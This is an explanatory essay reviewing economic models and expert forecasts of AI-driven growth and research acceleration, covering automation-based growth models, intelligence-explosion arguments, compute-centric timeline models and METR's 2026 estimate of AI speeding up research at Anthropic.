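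But a rising capital share doesn't show that σ is above 1. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is only 0.3, yet capital's share rises from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 because machines take over more tasks. The trend may also reverse. *AI and Scale* (2026) models companies' adoption of computer vision and finds that σ between AI and labour starts above 1 and later falls below it, while labour's share of income first falls and then recovers.

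Computing's share of income is a better test than investment, because heavy spending on data centres adds to the stock of information capital whether or not the computers ever earn back their cost. If that share started to rise quickly while computing kept getting cheaper, that would be consistent with a σ above 1, but also with computers taking over new tasks.

Manufacturing output per hour is a rough check on whether progress in computing is spreading to other industries. It has hardly grown since 2019 and fell 0.1% in the latest year. Faster growth would suggest that AI was helping businesses that mainly use it rather than build it, though manufacturing also includes computer makers.

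### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's model divides production into tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and companies use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. They also assume that companies tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first.

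They then split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and every other source of growth. Total factor productivity grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital earned 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% a year, and find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's share and adding the baseline gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year.

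In this model, if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero. So in this model, better hardware raises growth for long only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

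The size of the effect depends on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain almost none of the growth. A σ of 0.1 would lower the 87% to 57%. The results also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put machines' advantage at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all of the growth to automation.

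### Two forecasts

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people. Machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, which leads to more ideas.

In one scenario, past patterns continue. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the results from the March 2026 draft.

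| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk on the January draft, gives results for the fast and slow scenarios. If machines can eventually do every essential task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 in the fast scenario and in about two centuries in the slow one. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate in both scenarios. But in the slow scenario, whether that last 3% is ever automated makes almost no difference over the next 75 years.

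In May 2026, Jones presented an even faster scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere". In it, growth starts at 4.7%, rises to 7.3% and reaches 13% by 2040.

Both fast scenarios begin in 2020, and their projections for the first years were wrong. US business output grew 2.7% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, well below 4.2%. Starting the March scenario in 2027 would delay the point at which income becomes infinite from about 2060 to about 2067. The scenario is best read as a description of what would happen if all machines began to improve that quickly.

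The slow scenario is closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is approximately

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43x)/3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7%, Φ is just under 1. The threshold is 1.75%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in ChatGPT's estimates. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, Φ is about 2. Even then, growth takes 40 years to explode, because it has to wait for machines to take over the last weak links.

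### Whether AI can remove the last weak links

People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's measure. How long that share would take to fall to 1% depends heavily on the assumed speed of automation: about 173 years at the historical rate, 74 years if the share fell 4% a year, and ten if it fell 30% a year.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of the model but rejects this assumption. He argues that AI became a different kind of technology about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. McCluskey expects robots to match typical people at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

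McCluskey points out that if machines can do all the necessary work, the value of σ between human tasks no longer matters, and the remaining weak links would be things like energy. This follows from Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. But McCluskey's dates rely on extending METR's time horizons, which measure mainly software work, to physical tasks. Progress in programming is weak evidence about when a robot will be able to rewire an old house or help a patient with dementia through the night, two tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

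In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the model for assuming that new ideas improve all of a machine's abilities in a fixed pattern, when companies have strong reasons to concentrate research on the tasks that hold them back. If a task that earns 2% of income becomes a bottleneck, its price rises and automating it becomes more profitable. This would speed up the automation of bottleneck tasks, though some may stay difficult however much companies spend on them.

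Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Davidson and colleagues' model separates software from other research, but its result with bottlenecks again depends on how fast machines take over tasks. Coey also proposes adding digital workers that companies can build up through investment, so that slow-growing human labour no longer limits output. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

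The broadest reply is that earlier computers left people to do the cognitive work between calculations, such as deciding which matrix to invert, while a general AI could do that work too. Nordhaus, despite his negative tests, thought this would make AI different from steam or electricity. For example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but if the aircraft needs no pilot, labour no longer limits the number of flights.

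This is a good reason not to assume that AI will affect growth as little as earlier computers did. Those computers became 100 million times as powerful but still couldn't do most human tasks, so we can't infer from their history what happens when that limit disappears. Their history also gives us no reason to expect the limit to disappear soon. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists than before, with higher pay, because their job involves more than reading scans. Self-driving cars are still spreading gradually, more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

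Growth could be explosive for a while even if some weak links remain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that bottlenecks still allow "massive transitory gains" in output, and the formula for free tasks supports this. Suppose 95% of the economy becomes free over ten years. With a σ of 0.5, output rises 20-fold, or 35% a year. With a σ of 0.3, it rises only 3.6-fold, or 14% a year, if the people who did the free tasks stay idle. If they all moved successfully to the remaining 5%, output would rise about 72-fold with the same σ, or 53% a year.

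## Forecasts that start from trend lines

Some forecasts combine measured trends with assumptions about automation and bottlenecks in a single calculation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) comes closest to deriving rapid progress from the trends themselves, and concludes that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

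### From growth rates to a century in a decade

The first step is to estimate how fast the number of AI researchers could grow. The price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years, a drop of roughly tenfold a year. The compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI systems that companies could run. The estimate leaves out any gain from making the systems more intelligent.

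Human research effort grows only about 4% a year. As long as AI contributes little, its rapid growth hardly affects the total. But suppose AI and people each contribute one unit of research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. A year later, people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown 13-fold.

Growth could slow after parity, so they consider two scenarios for the following decade.

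| Annual growth | Recent trend | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | none | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running models | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

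The last step uses an equation like Jones's to convert research effort into progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce as much progress as a century would at today's pace. Effort rises far more than that in the conservative scenario, which they estimate would produce more than 300 years of progress.

This part of the argument holds under less favorable assumptions. If research effort grew 4% a year before parity, Jones's equation gives about 316 years of progress in the conservative scenario when λ is 1, and still about 222 years when λ is ½. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI grows only 2.5-fold a year, but combined with 2.5-fold growth in compute, AI research effort would still grow 6.25-fold a year.

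According to a LessWrong summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, very rapid progress should follow even if compute stops growing. The conservative scenario still assumes that compute for running models doubles every year. Without that growth, AI research effort would rise about 9,500-fold in a decade, enough for roughly 150 years of progress when λ is 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a much weaker argument when they say that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed 100-fold. Growth of 25-fold a year is an increase of 2,400%, and a hundredth of that is 24%. At 24% a year, AI research effort would rise less than ninefold in a decade, far short of the 600-fold they require. If the number of doublings per year fell 100-fold instead, AI research effort would grow by only 3.3% a year, more slowly than the human workforce.

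### What the trends leave out

The first premise that isn't a trend is parity, the point at which AI can do almost all the intellectual work of research. Growth in the number of AI copies can't establish this premise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They cite AI systems' rapid improvement on science questions and programming tasks, and the growing length of the tasks these systems can complete. They acknowledge that benchmarks differ from real research, in which people choose directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results.

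Another premise is that extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In support, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI researchers could design better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that society would have strong incentives to build more laboratories. They add that fields such as mathematics could advance quickly even if medicine did not. To allow for physical bottlenecks, they raise the required increase in research effort from about 1,000-fold, their rounded estimate, to 10,000-fold.

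That allowance is enough only if thinking is a good substitute for experiments. Suppose the two have equal weight in research, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is ½, and the capacity for experiments keeps growing by 4% a year. Unlimited AI labour then raises research effort to at most twice its normal level, and a decade brings at most about 17 years of normal progress.

The reply about mathematics is also better suited to counting discoveries than to forecasting economic output. Mathematics and software could advance by a century while slow progress elsewhere held back the economy. The trends make AI labour plentiful, but what that labour can achieve depends on parity and substitution. Advocates leave out these premises, which matter most, when they say that an explosion follows if current trends continue.

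### Three models of automation

Quantitative models express such premises as numbers that users can change. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was an early example. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the framework uses the human brain to estimate how much compute is needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. It then divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

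An important input is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, crossing it takes 3.7 years before allowing for any feedback. A smaller gap makes the transition faster.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this approach to the whole economy. One part of the model converts investment into effective compute, another converts effective compute into automated tasks, and a third calculates how automation affects output and investment. Higher output then pays for more compute.

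*GATE* calculates future investment rather than taking it as an input. The model assumes a planner who chooses investment to give people the greatest total benefit from consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much work AI will automate. Real investors don't know this and can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they would probably invest less. Users can add both problems to the model. *GATE* leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and shortages of data.

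The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on measures of AI performance instead of on the brain. The model first predicts when AI could replace a company's programmers. It then predicts when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Finally, it estimates how fast AI improves once it no longer needs human researchers.

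| | Davidson's framework | *GATE* | AI Futures Project's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs from data | Growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency | Trends in compute and algorithms, economic estimates | Compute, time horizons, company revenue, staff surveys |
| Compute needed for full automation | Judged from the brain | Judged from the brain, adjustable | Extrapolated to a guessed level of performance |
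| Gap between partial and full automation | Judgement | Judgement, adjustable | Judgement about how quickly research taste follows coding |
| Substitution between inputs (σ) | Judgement | Adjustable | Judgement about how far experimental compute limits research |
| Returns to research | Past estimates, extended into the future | Adjustable | Judgement about how quickly ideas get harder to find |
| Result | AGI in 2040, later revised | AGI in 2034 with median settings | Full automation of coding around 2028, in Kokotajlo's mid-2026 forecast |
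| Probably the most influential input | Compute needed for full automation | Compute needed for full automation | Growth of coding speed-ups, then of research taste |

The compute needed for full automation has such a large effect on the first two models' forecasts because its value is uncertain by several powers of ten. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by 2.8 years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and by 4.8 years if growth slows to 4.2-fold. Cotra's full range of requirements, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations, corresponds to almost 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one.

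Compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. Newer data moved the framework's median date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, but its basic structure stayed the same.

### How a coding trend becomes a date

A simple version of the AI Futures Project's calculation shows how its forecast combines measurements and guesses. In August 2026, the project published estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers. He thought AI made programmers 2 times as fast as they would be without it. Subtracting 1 from this multiple gives a gain of 1, which he expected to double every five months. He expected full automation of coding to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19.

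A gain that doubles every five months takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of about May 2028. Doubling every three and a half months would give November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast in August 2026, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, five-month doublings would give 2030.

The 20-fold threshold is the least certain part. As a commenter on the forecast points out, making programmers much faster doesn't show that AI can work without them. A company could get a 20-fold gain and still need people to catch rare but serious mistakes.

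The group's main disagreement about what happens after coding is automated is over research taste. According to an AI Futures Project comment, the assumed rate of improvement in taste is the biggest reason Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect different speeds of progress. On the model's scale, Lifland's median for this rate is 2.3 and Kokotajlo's is 3. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress can accelerate without more compute. Otherwise the acceleration fades, and AI may need much more compute to go far beyond human ability.

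A more detailed model still depends on judgement. The model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. The simpler model's median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. These results assume that compute keeps growing at current rates, which becomes hard to afford around the end of the decade.

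### One compute path, two economies

The same growth in compute can lead to very different economies. Suppose AI companies can run the equivalent of 7 million workers today, which is Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone. Suppose also that the number of chips and the efficiency of running AI each grow 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers grows 6.25-fold a year. Finally, assume that the world has 3.5 billion human workers, labour earns 60% of income, and the stock of buildings and ordinary machines stays fixed.

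In the first economy, AI and robots can do everything people do. In the second, AI can do only half of all tasks, σ between the two halves is ½, and people stay in their current jobs. The table shows how fast output grows each year.

| Year | AI workers at the end of the year | Growth if AI can do all work | Growth if AI can do half the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44 million | 0.6% | 0.6% |
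| 2 | 273 million | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.7 billion | 21% | 14% |
| 4 | 11 billion | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 67 billion | 161% | 7% |
| 6 | 417 billion | 193% | 1% |

The two economies look almost identical for the first two years, so neither the compute trend nor early growth figures would distinguish them. By the end of year six, output is nearly 18 times its starting level in the first economy and about 1.5 times in the second.

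The second result depends partly on people staying in their jobs. If they could move immediately to the tasks AI can't do, output would grow by 53% in year four. Growth would then fall to 15% in year five and almost stop soon afterwards, with output about 2.3 times its original level.

### Why forecasts changed in 2026

Forecasts can change substantially for reasons other than compute. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, more because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up research than because of new data. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

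A much larger change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

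In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support these dates, giving results from July 2027 to mid-2028. But some rely on the same kind of evidence, such as Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group also kept only the simulations from its old model that matched METR's estimate, and their median was February 2027. Since that speed-up was very unlikely under the model, the model's assumptions about what happens next may also be wrong.

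Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of speed also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since a temporary speed-up is possible even when r is below 1. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR's estimate is strong evidence that AI already contributes to research, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration compounds.

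### Forecasters who see the same trends

Forecasters with access to the same compute data disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of *Explosive growth from AI automation*, gives 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

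Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a roughly fixed amount of compute and data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely within three years. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research soon, probably followed by a large acceleration. Better data on chip sales would do little to settle this, because they disagree about what AI could achieve without more chips.

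Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion will come early, but he and Besiroglu give even odds to explosive growth this century if AI can do most human work. These views are compatible because Erdil expects that kind of AI to take longer to develop.

Other forecasts from November 2026 fall at various points between and around these two:

- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, explains. He had argued for a year and a half that AI's limited ability to learn on the job held back its usefulness.
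- Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

These probabilities refer to different events, and some assume that nobody slows development, so they aren't directly comparable.

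METR (2025) ran a more controlled comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with strong records of general prediction, answered the same questions. As noted earlier, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The acceleration had to compress the growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024 into two years. If training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold in the earlier period, effective compute would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year during those two years. If training compute still grew fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 432-fold. The forecasters therefore considered a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely, and expected improvements made after a model's main training to accelerate most.

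They also answered conditional questions. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts raised their median forecast only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. Assuming success on day-long tasks changed their forecasts little, because many already expected it by 2027. The experts would consider the acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

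The groups disagreed even more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress. The exact medians mean little with so few participants, but the participants' reasons are informative. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such rapid change.
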